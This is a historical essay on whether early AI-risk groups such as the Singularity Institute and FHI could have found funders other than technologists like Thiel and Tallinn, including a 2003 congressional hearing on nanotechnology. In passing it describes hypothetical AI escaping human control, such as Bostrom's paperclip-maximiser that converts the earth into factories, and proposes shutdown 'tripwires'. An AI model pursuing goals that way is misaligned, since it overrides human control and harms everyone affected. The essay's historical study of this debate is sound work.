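# Did early AI risk advocates have a realistic alternative to funding from technologists and billionaires?

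## The claim, the early advocates and the test for an alternative

Between 2000 and 2014 a handful of small organisations, most of them in the United States and Britain, warned that advanced AI could escape human control, with catastrophic results. They relied largely on donations from people who had made their money in computing or on the internet. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, among the key early funders. Critics have held this funding against the advocates ever since. Defenders usually reply that the advocates had no choice, because nobody else was interested.

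That defence is a historical claim, so evidence can count for or against it. But people use it to mean at least two different things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

### What the early advocates feared, and who they were

The early advocates used "AI risk" to mean the danger that AI systems more capable than people would escape human control and do catastrophic harm. This danger does not depend on malice, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 with a thought experiment retold in *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). Someone gives a powerful AI the job of improving a paperclip factory's output. The AI improves itself to do the job better, and eventually turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip plants. In the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom argued that most final goals would lead to similar results, and that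 nobody yet knew how to give such a machine a goal that would truly benefit people.

This rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, often called the singularity. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that is better at design than its engineers can build a better successor, which can build a better one still, and each round may take less time than the last. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it, and the early advocates worried that it might not be.

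A short chronology, mostly after Timelines Wiki, covers the organisations that matter:

- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founds the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins.
- 2005: Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. In the same year AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, holds a symposium on machine ethics, which is research on building moral rules or limits into computers and robots.
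- 2006: the Singularity Institute starts its Singularity Summits, yearly conferences that run until 2012.
- 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong, a discussion site that becomes a recruiting ground for the Institute.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind, a London company that aims to build general AI.
- 2011: Seth Baum and Tony Barrett found the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group.
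- 2012 to 2013: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk takes shape at Cambridge. The Singularity Institute renames itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind, Tallinn and others found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, and Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on AI risk.

The same few people appear repeatedly. Tallinn, for example, co-founded both the Cambridge centre and FLI and, as Fortune (2020) reported, was a prominent donor to FHI. The Singularity Institute's first stated purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and its emphasis on reducing the danger from unfriendly ones came later. A software millionaire is presumably more likely than a research council to fund a plan to build such a machine.

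The period ends in 2014 because AI risk gained a larger public audience that year. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, dates the first loud public warning to an April 2014 article by Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. *Superintelligence* followed within months, and Elon Musk made his remark about "summoning the demon" in October.

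### Two forms of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that only technologists cared about AI risk before 2014. The weak version is that others may have cared, but none of them would have paid for work on loss of control.

Few people state the strong form of the claim so baldly. Bostrom came close in May 2015, when he told The Register (2015) that the problem of controlling intelligent machines had "been almost completely ignored until recently". The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for Britain's 2021 research assessment, described a "distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" before Bostrom's book. Neither source is neutral, because Bostrom was promoting an argument he wanted people to see as urgent, and Oxford was asking assessors to credit the university with ending the neglect.

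Krueger's testimony is better because he went in expecting something else. When he joined the deep learning group at Montreal in 2013, one of the best in the world, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might welcome AI replacing humanity, or might never have considered the matter. Most had never considered it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI, and Krueger replied that it would probably eat the earth. The others at the table looked at him as if he were crazy. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that after Bostrom's book forced the subject on researchers, virtually every one he raised it with mocked him. Numbers from outside academia fit this picture. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, a researcher who stayed with people worried about AI south of San Francisco in 2009, counted about twenty of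 them locally, plus many more who commented on the blogs.

Still, the strong form of the claim is false if "nobody" is taken literally. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of general AI at some length in a 2004 book, and MIRI later described his analysis as apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky in December 2009. These two examples don't amount to a constituency, though.

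Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at FHI from its first months to its last, is a more careful advocate of the weak form. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders, he writes, prefer research with high prestige, a known track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. The preferences are understandable. A track record helps reviewers guess whether a team will deliver, and a disciplinary home helps funders decide who the reviewers should be. A panel has very little basis for judging a proposal that draws on philosophy, computer science and economics to study machines that do not exist yet.

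The pressure continued after money arrived. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire. According to an online comment that Sandberg reproduces, without enough private donors the institute had to "chase academic funding pots", which meant working on less relevant things.

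This is a good argument, but Sandberg's generalisation covers only academic funders. Charitable foundations, insurers and small donors do not send proposals to philosophers for review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that federal agencies have limited interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values, so most groups turn to donors who already fear the technology. But the article is describing recent years, and the magazine's main funder is one of those donors. The article also gives the other side some support, since it describes the field as "especially walled off, intentionally so".

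The common defence tends to conflate interest with willingness to pay, though either can exist without the other. Posner was interested, but as a law professor he was not in a position to fund salaries. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, but that grant is no evidence that anyone in Brussels was worried about runaway machines. Posner's book can therefore refute the strong form of the claim without affecting the weak form. Bostrom's remark, even if wholly accurate, shows that people were not thinking about the problem; it doesn't show that a funder would have turned down a proposal. Krueger's labmates had not encountered the question, so they had not rejected it.

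### The case that the advocates chose their patrons

Critics argue that the early advocates courted wealthy technologists, and reject the defence that they had to. *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), a Salon article by the philosopher and historian Émile Torres, recounts that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010, Hassabis then went to Thiel's house to ask for money, and Thiel put $1.85 million into DeepMind. Tallinn invested the following year. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, the Institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, launched the Summits and won Thiel as a donor. The Institute was doing more than accepting whatever money it was offered when it moved near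 the donors and held a yearly event with one of them.

Tallinn's case may be more informative. Torres writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts persuaded Tallinn that AI could threaten human existence, though Fortune instead credits his experience as an investor in DeepMind. If Torres is right, the advocates gained a donor mainly by persuading him, rather than by finding someone who already shared their concern. That raises the question of whether the same effort could have persuaded a foundation officer or a science minister.

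But Torres mainly criticizes the advocates for their part in starting the race to build general AI, and the essay names no foundation or agency that would have paid for the work instead. Courting Thiel is also what one would expect of advocates who had no other source of money. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in Transformer in 2026, is more about allies than money, and faults a technical community for sounding the alarm "before building a broadly-appealing coalition". That implies advocates could have won over a wider audience, though that audience may not have existed in 2008.

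The argument matters because by the early 2020s many AI ethics researchers, who study present harms from AI such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation, were openly hostile to the AI risk community. Money is part of their complaint. *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, a 2022 Wired essay by Timnit Gebru, one of the best known of these researchers, lists Thiel, Tallinn and Musk among the billionaires behind the effort to prevent an AI apocalypse. AlgorithmWatch, a group concerned with present harms, points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, directed to safety research with a focus on alignment. The early advocates bear some responsibility for an association that later lost them allies if they could have found other backers, but if they couldn't, the work was impossible without it. Their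 opponents in industry now use the association too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that political committees with money from Meta and OpenAI accuse the safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, an AI company in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors.

### What counts as a realistic alternative

A realistic alternative is a backer or an audience that passes four tests: it existed at the time, the advocates could have reached it, it had enough to give, and it would not have required them to drop the subject of AI risk.

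The first test rules out hindsight. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a focus area in 2016, so it was no help to anyone in 2008. Reach is harder to judge, because it varied with who was asking. Bostrom heard through a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that the entrepreneur James Martin meant to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he took his case to the university's development office. Yudkowsky, with no university post, had no such office to go to. (Martin had made his money in information technology, so Oxford's address did not by itself take FHI outside tech-elite patronage.)

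A backer did not have to match Thiel to provide "enough" money, since two salaries for two years would have made a visible difference to either institute. Ough says that Martin's first grant to FHI covered a few people for three years. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that the whole field spent about $3.28 million as late as 2015. This counts against the weak form, because more people could have supplied a small sum than a large one. For an audience, "enough" means something like enough public support to bring in small donations or to make a politician listen.

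The fourth test, whether the funder would support the work the advocate wanted to do, is the easiest to overlook. A hypothetical charitable trust in 2007 has an open call for research on safe engineering and usually grants $300,000 over two years. An advocate applies, and the programme officer likes the proposal and offers the full sum, provided the work deals with accidents involving hospital robots already in use. The advocate must drop everything about machines more capable than people, because the trustees think it is science fiction. The trust exists, the advocate can reach it, and it has the money, but it is not an alternative because the advocate would have to abandon the work that needed funding.

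If the trust instead agreed to fund the work on superhuman machines but required a sober title, a university co-author and a quarterly report, the conditions would be a nuisance, but the grant would pass the test. Real cases fall in between. Sandberg recalls that FHI delivered what the European Union had paid for while keeping a protected space for the questions its staff cared about. A grant like that can support an advocate, but it pays for work on another subject, so by itself it fails the test. It would pass only if the funder had accepted loss of control as part of the work.

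A funding choice was forced if the advocates had no realistic alternative when they made it, and open if they had at least one and did not take it. Each decision has to be judged separately, because the Singularity Institute in 2001 and FHI in 2011 faced different options. An open choice was not necessarily a bad one, since a rich donor who asked few questions may well have been better for the research than a foundation that required more paperwork. A documented refusal is good evidence that a choice was forced. The lack of a grant is weak evidence if nobody applied, and one then has to look at what the funder was paying for at the time and on what terms.

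## Who paid for the Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013

The Singularity Institute relied on internet money from the beginning, years before Thiel gave it anything. Its co-founders Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins paid for its early work. The institute initially aimed to speed AI up. When it gained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite itself. He also listed work on "Friendly AI", meaning goals that would keep such a program benevolent, so safety was an early part of the plan to build it. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute kept its original mission on its tax forms until 2006.

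The institute's early finances were tiny. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's study of its tax filings posted on LessWrong, found that the institute used the short form for small charities from 2002 to 2004 and ended 2004 with about $32,000. From 2002 to 2005, it paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. Because he was also an officer, the institute specified in its filings that no public funds went into those grants. This suggests that insiders, most likely the Atkinses, paid for them.

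Nobody seems to have looked for other backers in 2000, and it is hard to think of one that would have agreed. Yudkowsky was 20 and had never attended college. A research council would have had to fund him to build a machine that most computer scientists either thought was decades away or did not think about.

### The move west and the Summits

By 2005 Yudkowsky had come to see badly designed AI as a mortal danger, and the institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. Some LessWrong readers later asked why a group that mostly wrote essays needed to be in one of the most expensive places in the world. Under *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the same study of the filings, one commenter answered that no other place had so many potential donors, critics and employees, and doubted that Thiel would ever have backed an institute in Atlanta. He compared it with the Wikimedia Foundation,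 which runs Wikipedia and moved from Florida to San Francisco in 2007 or 2008. Multi-million-dollar donations and grants followed within a year or two. The comparison supports the move, but because Wikimedia's new money included grants, it is also slight evidence against the idea that moving committed the institute to private patrons.

Thiel's support began with matching offers, in which a donor promises to add a dollar for each dollar others give. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* dates the first to February 2006, when he put up $100,000, and adds that he joined the institute's advisory board. In May 2007 the institute launched a $400,000 challenge to pay for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", as Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported. Thiel supplied half of the matching money, according to Live Forever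 Club. These headline figures overstate what the institute received in any one year, and the filings record $125,000 from Thiel in 2007.

The appeal for that challenge, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, described the coming of powerful AI as "the opportunity and the risk". Kurzweil, the best-known optimist about the singularity, joined the board at about the same time. An appeal like this could attract donors who were excited about AI as well as those who were frightened of it.

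The first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006, had a similarly broad group of participants. The invitation, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, named Thiel and Emerson as moderators. The speakers included Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer with no stake in the computer industry, took part by video link.

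The institute priced the early Summits to reach people rather than to make money. *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (Emerson, 2007) lists a price of $50 for two days and points out that such events normally cost hundreds. The 2007 Summit cost the institute about $102,000. Later Summits earned more from tickets and sponsors, and the 2010 Summit was the first to produce a surplus. The conferences also drew coverage from *Time*, the *Guardian* and *Popular Science*, more press than the institute's papers ever got.

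### What Thiel and Tallinn wanted

Thiel may not have given to the institute mainly out of concern about AI. In December 2010 he invited wealthy people to an evening of "Breakthrough Philanthropy" and offered to match their gifts to eight organisations, up to $1,000 per guest for each one. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came. On that estimate, the institute could have gained at most $200,000 from Thiel that night. It was the only one of the eight known mainly for warning about AI. The others included the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build self-governing communities at sea, the SENS Foundation, which worked on reversing ageing, and the X Prize Foundation. The mix looks like the choice of someone who thought technology was moving too slowly.

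Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, noticed the mismatch at the time. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he concluded from watching Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits that both probably disagreed with the institute's views. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was generally good, an odd position for someone funding people who expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky suggested that the two men might be backing the Summit, or ambitious technology in general. This was an outsider's impression, but it fits the list of eight.

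If it is right, Thiel got what he paid for. The Summits gave him a stage and introduced him to people who were starting companies. The most valuable meeting was with DeepMind's founders, around the 2010 Summit. He then invested $1.85 million in DeepMind, by Torres's account, which is more than his foundation has ever given the institute. Thiel later became disappointed with the institute, and MIRI now lists his foundation among past supporters, a category for donors who have given less than $500 in the last five years.

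Tallinn's motives were much closer to the institute's own. In an interview in February 2011, staff told Karnofsky (2011) that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area before giving, looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. In a phone call three months later, published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn put the chance of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the work to looking for a cure for a terminal disease. He also said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. That settles a disagreement between Torres and Fortune in Torres's favour, by showing that the advocates persuaded Tallinn to become a donor.

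Tallinn wanted the institute to do research. When asked whether it should raise awareness or build tools, he said tools were clearly more valuable, and gave as one example "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it began to behave unexpectedly. He did not ask for commercial products, and thought demanding them would be like insisting that the cure for a fatal illness also have some other use. As a patron, he interfered very little with the subject of the research. He also thought the institute had enough money for what it was doing.

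Donors gained formal power over the institute. The board's membership changed after a theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget. By 2011 the board consisted of three recent major donors plus Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's president. There is no sign that the donors used their majority to push the institute away from AI risk, but the arrangement suggests that looking independent of them was not a priority.

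Some of the sharpest objections to Thiel came from people who shared the institute's interest in radical technology. James Hughes, a sociologist and former executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, belonged to the left wing of transhumanism, which advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. In 2012 he complained that Thiel's patronage had strengthened the movement's libertarians and singularity enthusiasts at the left's expense. This has some force as a political complaint, since a movement's richest donor can shift the balance between its factions without telling anyone what to say.

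It contains very little that points to another source of funds. By December 2010, Hughes's old association, renamed Humanity Plus, was itself one of the eight groups at Thiel's event. Left-leaning transhumanists could have offered readers, volunteers, some small donations and a public image less tied to one libertarian investor, but they could not have paid the salaries.

### Income, and who supplied it

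Tax filings give a clear picture from 2010 onward. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Total income | Donations | Programme income | Asset sales | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $158,891 | $0 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,314,099 |
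| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $702,093 |

Programme income came almost entirely from the Summit and provided little independent funding. It made up 30% of total income in 2011, but the Institute spent most of it on running the conference. Staff told Karnofsky that the Summit was only slightly profitable.

The record is patchier for the years before 2010. The institute took in $631,794 in 2009. In 2007, Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000) gave a total of $323,000. According to *SIAI*, these three gifts made up most of that year's donations. Its author wrote that he had been wrong to expect a broad base of small donors.

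Thiel's share is easiest to estimate for 2010. Staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be 36% to 50% of the total. But they were speaking from memory, and the 2010 filing shows more money than they remembered. If Thiel gave the full $250,000 in that calendar year, he provided about a third of donations and 27% of total income.

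Thiel's long-run share was probably no higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Top Contributors* credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all. Donations from 2010 to 2013 came to $3.76 million, and the three large gifts of 2007 bring the known total to $4.08 million. If the Thiel Foundation figure includes Thiel's personal gifts, he supplied at most 40% of donations up to 2013, even if all his money had arrived by then. The true share must be lower, because the known total leaves out every other year and the smaller gifts of 2007.

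So Thiel was the most important donor for several years, but his gifts did not make up most of the budget. Most of the other large donors whose backgrounds are known also came from computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Transparency and Financials* describes most of the donors who have given at least $500,000. Besides Thiel and Tallinn, the individuals include the developer of a video codec library and the developer of two currency exchange systems. The donors' totals, including Tallinn's $1,631,447, run to 2026, so some of the money came long after 2013. Tallinn's total also counts matching funds that his gifts brought in. But it seems unlikely that the donor base was less technical in 2008 than it is now.

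### Could small donors have paid for it?

MIRI counts 4,813 contributors over the 26 years from its founding to April 2026. If each had given $200, the total would have been about $960,000, or $37,000 a year. Small donors on this scale could have supported one modestly paid person, such as Anna Salamon, a researcher the institute was paying $36,000 in early 2011.

The $200 average is an assumption, and a more devoted following might have given more, but the gap is large. Replacing Thiel's $250,000 with $100 gifts would have taken 2,500 donors every year, more than half as many people as the institute has attracted in its whole existence. A 2011 Facebook drive for small donations had raised just over $9,600 when Louie Helm, who was coordinating volunteers, asked LessWrong readers to push it past $10,000.

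In early 2011 the institute had four full-time employees, who together earned about $226,000 a year: Yudkowsky at $80,000, Vassar at $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey at $50,000, and Salamon. It spent another $15,000 a month on a programme that gave visiting fellows room, board and in some cases a stipend. Without Thiel's money, the institute would still have raised between $250,000 and $450,000 from other donors and the Summit, by the staff's own estimate. That would have covered the four salaries, but the institute would probably have had to end the fellows programme. Staff said the programme attracted almost enough donations to pay for itself, so ending it would also have reduced the institute's income.

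This counts against the claim that the institute could not have existed without Thiel, at least by 2010. But without him, it would have survived on money from Tallinn and other well-off technologists, with small donors filling the gaps. Small donors alone could not realistically have supported it.

Under American tax law, small gifts also allowed the institute to accept large ones. A public charity normally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public, and a single donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. During one $125,000 fundraising drive, the institute was running short of the required public support.

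### Universities and grant-makers

A university post would have given Yudkowsky a salary, a reputation and staff who knew how to apply for grants, but his lack of a degree was the obvious obstacle. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* called him an autodidact whose edges formal education had never dulled. This was partly a compliment, but appointment committees rarely consider a lack of formal education a strength.

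The institute's people gave talks and wrote papers, including several for philosophy and computing conferences in 2009, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for the academic collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In 2011 Karnofsky still found the publication record thin, and he doubted that philosophy papers were the right kind of evidence. Staff replied that they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for instance, had started designing a programming language called Flare, then dropped it because he decided it was the wrong problem.

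Some of the distance was deliberate. Staff told Karnofsky that the institute wanted friendly AI to come before unfriendly AI, so publishing generally useful insights about building AI could work directly against its mission. They also had a low opinion of academic working conditions. Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows programme, described the appeal of a planned group in which scientists could work without worrying about teaching or grant applications. According to a commenter on *SIAI Fundraising*, Yudkowsky had held back his work on decision theory partly to see whether a university would offer him a PhD for it. If the commenter was right, he wanted the credential, but on terms that universities almost never offer.

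By 2011, the institute was trying to change this. Salamon and Carl Shulman, another researcher, were working to get its ideas into academic journals, explicitly to improve its prestige. The plan was sensible and could have started five years earlier.

No application from the institute to a government agency or an outside foundation has turned up for these years, and its staff mentioned none when Karnofsky went through its finances with them. In April 2011, *SIAI Fundraising* put grant writing first on a list of ideas for raising money and proposed that LessWrong volunteers look into which grants existed. Its writer, who admitted to knowing little about grant writing, was not on the staff and may have missed past attempts. But the proposal would be strange if the institute had already spent a decade applying for grants and being turned down.

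Foundation money was also possible. MIRI's list of contributors includes the Maurice Amado Foundation ($106,000) and the Casey & Family Foundation ($60,000), although it gives no dates, and a family foundation may follow the interests of one relative. The large foundations and the government agencies were untested as funders. Most would probably have refused, but the institute's record doesn't show that they did.

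### The one documented refusal

GiveWell's assessment is the best evidence of how somebody outside the institute's usual circle would have judged it. GiveWell advised donors on where their money would do the most good, and had made its name evaluating charities in areas such as international aid. It also took the subject seriously. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. He said he would attend that year's Summit, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor.

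When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they were not asking for a recommendation. They had no immediate plans for using more money, though they thought a team to build friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky told them he would change his mind if he saw publications, patents, endorsements from impressive people, or commercially viable products in harmless areas such as speech recognition. The institute agreed that it needed publications and better affiliations but resisted developing products because it feared spreading knowledge that would help people build dangerous AI.

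His long critique of May 2012 went further, and argued that the institute's work, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely. He had three main objections:

- *A "friendly" AI would probably still be disastrous.* Karnofsky imagined that the institute had designed an AI with what it believed were safe goals, had 100 of the world's best qualified people check the argument, and then switched the machine on. He put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
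- *The institute ignored a safer design.* Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides what to do. Karnofsky called this a "tool", as opposed to an "agent" that carries out the plan itself, and thought that advanced AI could work the same way. He found almost nothing in the institute's writing that addressed the possibility.
- *The work would probably turn out to be irrelevant.* It assumed a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised programs improved step by step instead, they would change the field so much that nobody would need a theory from 2012.

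Tallinn had already answered the second objection in his emails with Karnofsky the year before. He argued that a tool that can identify which action would best achieve a goal becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects it to a trivial program that repeatedly queries it for the next step and carries out the answer. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car, and that connecting it to one was neither easy nor tempting. Tallinn had the stronger argument, because a machine that acts on its own advice would be useful enough to tempt people to build one.

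The organisational complaints were harder to answer. Karnofsky listed the lack of impressive endorsements, the theft, and the time staff spent on blog posts and on teaching people to think more rationally instead of on AI. He also objected that staff and supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational, with few achievements to back it up. He thought withholding money would probably do more for the institute's own mission than giving it.

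The institute took the criticism surprisingly well. Luke Muehlhauser, its new executive director, read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. In a comment under the published post, he added that the institute was undergoing "comprehensive changes". He and Yudkowsky posted longer replies later that year.

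GiveWell's refusal complicates the common defence. In the same critique, Karnofsky called reducing threats to human survival a promising area for donors, and he suggested that people who cared about it set up a fund and wait for better organisations to appear. He turned down the institute because he thought its arguments were weak and its management was poor, not because he wanted it to drop AI risk. The institute could have improved its management, but the disagreement about friendly AI was harder to resolve, so a well-run institute with the same theories might have been refused too.

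Even if GiveWell had supported the Singularity Institute, the money might still have come from a technology billionaire. The branch of GiveWell that was considering such causes grew into Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, which has since given MIRI $15.9 million.

### From conferences to research

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its name to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training company that Kurzweil had co-founded, and a month later the institute renamed itself MIRI. It had also been spinning off its training in rational thinking into a separate organisation. These changes left a small research group, roughly what Tallinn had asked for in 2011.

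With this change, programme income fell from $295,086 to $1,203 and spending almost halved. The filings also record about $698,000 from asset sales across 2012 and 2013. Some of this may have come from the sale to Singularity University, but the summary figures don't identify the assets, and sales of donated securities would appear under the same heading.

Donations rose 32% in the year after the last Summit. The conferences may have helped the institute find donors, but it did not need to keep holding them to keep the donors it had. It finished 2013 with net assets of $1.78 million, enough for about two and a half years at that year's spending, and it could have lost 47% of its 2013 donations and still covered its costs for the year. The institute had good reason to court Thiel in 2005, when it was nearly broke and had no obvious alternative, but by 2013 it could have afforded to turn him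 down.

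## The US Congress and the 2003 nanotechnology law

The Singularity Institute doesn't seem to have asked any government for money, so its history can't show how a government would have answered. But in April 2003 a committee of the US House of Representatives discussed machines that might surpass people, and by December Congress had passed a law telling federal agencies to take that possibility into account. The same committee refused to reserve any money for studying it.

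The law was about nanotechnology, the study and control of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The word had two very different meanings. In the near term it meant products such as sunscreens made with extremely small particles, some of which can enter living cells. In the long term it meant molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build almost any object atom by atom and might have to copy themselves to make useful quantities. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* and an earlier essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy had made many people afraid that such machines would multiply out of control. AI came into the debate partly because people expected nanotechnology to lead to much more powerful computers.

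### The hearing of 9 April 2003

Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Michael Honda, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill to give the government's nanotechnology programme a permanent legal basis. The White House was asking for $849 million for the programme in 2004. Before the committee voted on the bill, Boehlert held a hearing on what the technology might do to society.

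Kurzweil and three others testified at the House Committee on Science hearing transcribed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Vicki Colvin, a chemist, ran a federally funded centre at Rice University that studied how nanoparticles behave in the body and the environment. Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in decisions that scientists and companies usually make for them. Christine Peterson was president of the Foresight Institute, a Silicon Valley nonprofit founded in 1986 to prepare the world for molecular manufacturing.

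Boehlert asked each of them for the most serious legitimate concern about nanotechnology. Kurzweil named self-replicating machines and deliberate misuse, Colvin named the health effects of particles already in use, and Winner named irreversible harm. Peterson agreed with Colvin that near-term effects needed more funding, and asked for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was possible. None of the four named machine intelligence as a concern.

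Brad Sherman, a Democrat from the Los Angeles area, raised the prospect of superhuman intelligence himself. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe", more so than nuclear fusion, because intelligence had given people fusion. He said the last big increase in intelligence came when Cro-Magnons met Neanderthals, and the next might be humanity's offspring, its competitor, or a bit of both. His five minutes were up, so he asked the witnesses to shout out how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's, and advised them to pick a number too large for anyone to hold them to.

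Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029. Colvin said 45 years, and Peterson said 25 to 30. Winner said, "Actually, I hope never." He thought the public would be deeply distressed to learn that science was heading toward a successor to the human species, and he asked why taxpayers should fund it. Kurzweil replied that people would enhance themselves with the technology instead of giving way to it. Peterson said she was surprised that anyone had asked.

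These numbers have very little value as forecasts. They are better evidence of how people in Washington could discuss the subject, because no witness called the question absurd. Colvin came closest later in the hearing, when Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, asked her about Winner's fears. She called them "very, very far out things" that were hard to study with any accuracy.

Some members were less patient. Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, worried that panels on social consequences would give a platform to "nuts". Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, complained in his written statement that some groups were raising money by blurring the line between real risks and science fiction. Advocates of work on AI risk would have faced the same accusation.

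Sherman's fear also differed from the early advocates'. In an interview for The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), he said nobody knew whether engineers could make a computer "self-aware and ambitious". He thought genetic engineers had a head start, because living things already care about their own survival. Bostrom's paperclip machine needs only a goal and enough ability to pursue it, not self-awareness or ambition in this sense. The advocates could have explained this to Sherman without first having to persuade him that the subject was serious.

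### What Congress accepted and refused

The House Committee on Science voted on the bill on 1 May. Its report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records four relevant proposals from Sherman, two made jointly with Bell. The members agreed by voice vote that research on social and ethical concerns should cover the possible development of nonhuman intelligence. They also agreed to order a study on safe nanotechnology that would look at AI among other things, and to require the government to report its spending on social and ethical research each year. But they voted down the proposal to set aside at least 5% of the programme's total funding for that research.

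The 5% figure had a precedent in the Human Genome Project. Colvin had told the hearing that the Department of Energy devoted 3% to 5% of its money for the project to studies of this kind, and both she and Kurzweil recommended something similar for nanotechnology. The members argued mainly about whether Congress should fix an amount at all, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). So the vote doesn't show that they rejected work on superhuman machines in particular. In its report, the committee went further than Sherman's amendment and asked for efforts to address technologies that might create entities more intelligent than the average person.

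President Bush signed the final version on 3 December. In the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, Public Law 108-153, Sherman's phrase about nonhuman intelligence had become more specific. Section 2(b)(10) requires the programme to consider social concerns while the technology is being developed, including its possible use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". It lists four ways of doing so:

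- a research programme on ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, with widely published results
- activities on these concerns at the new nanotechnology research centres
- combining this research with the technical work, as far as possible
- regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

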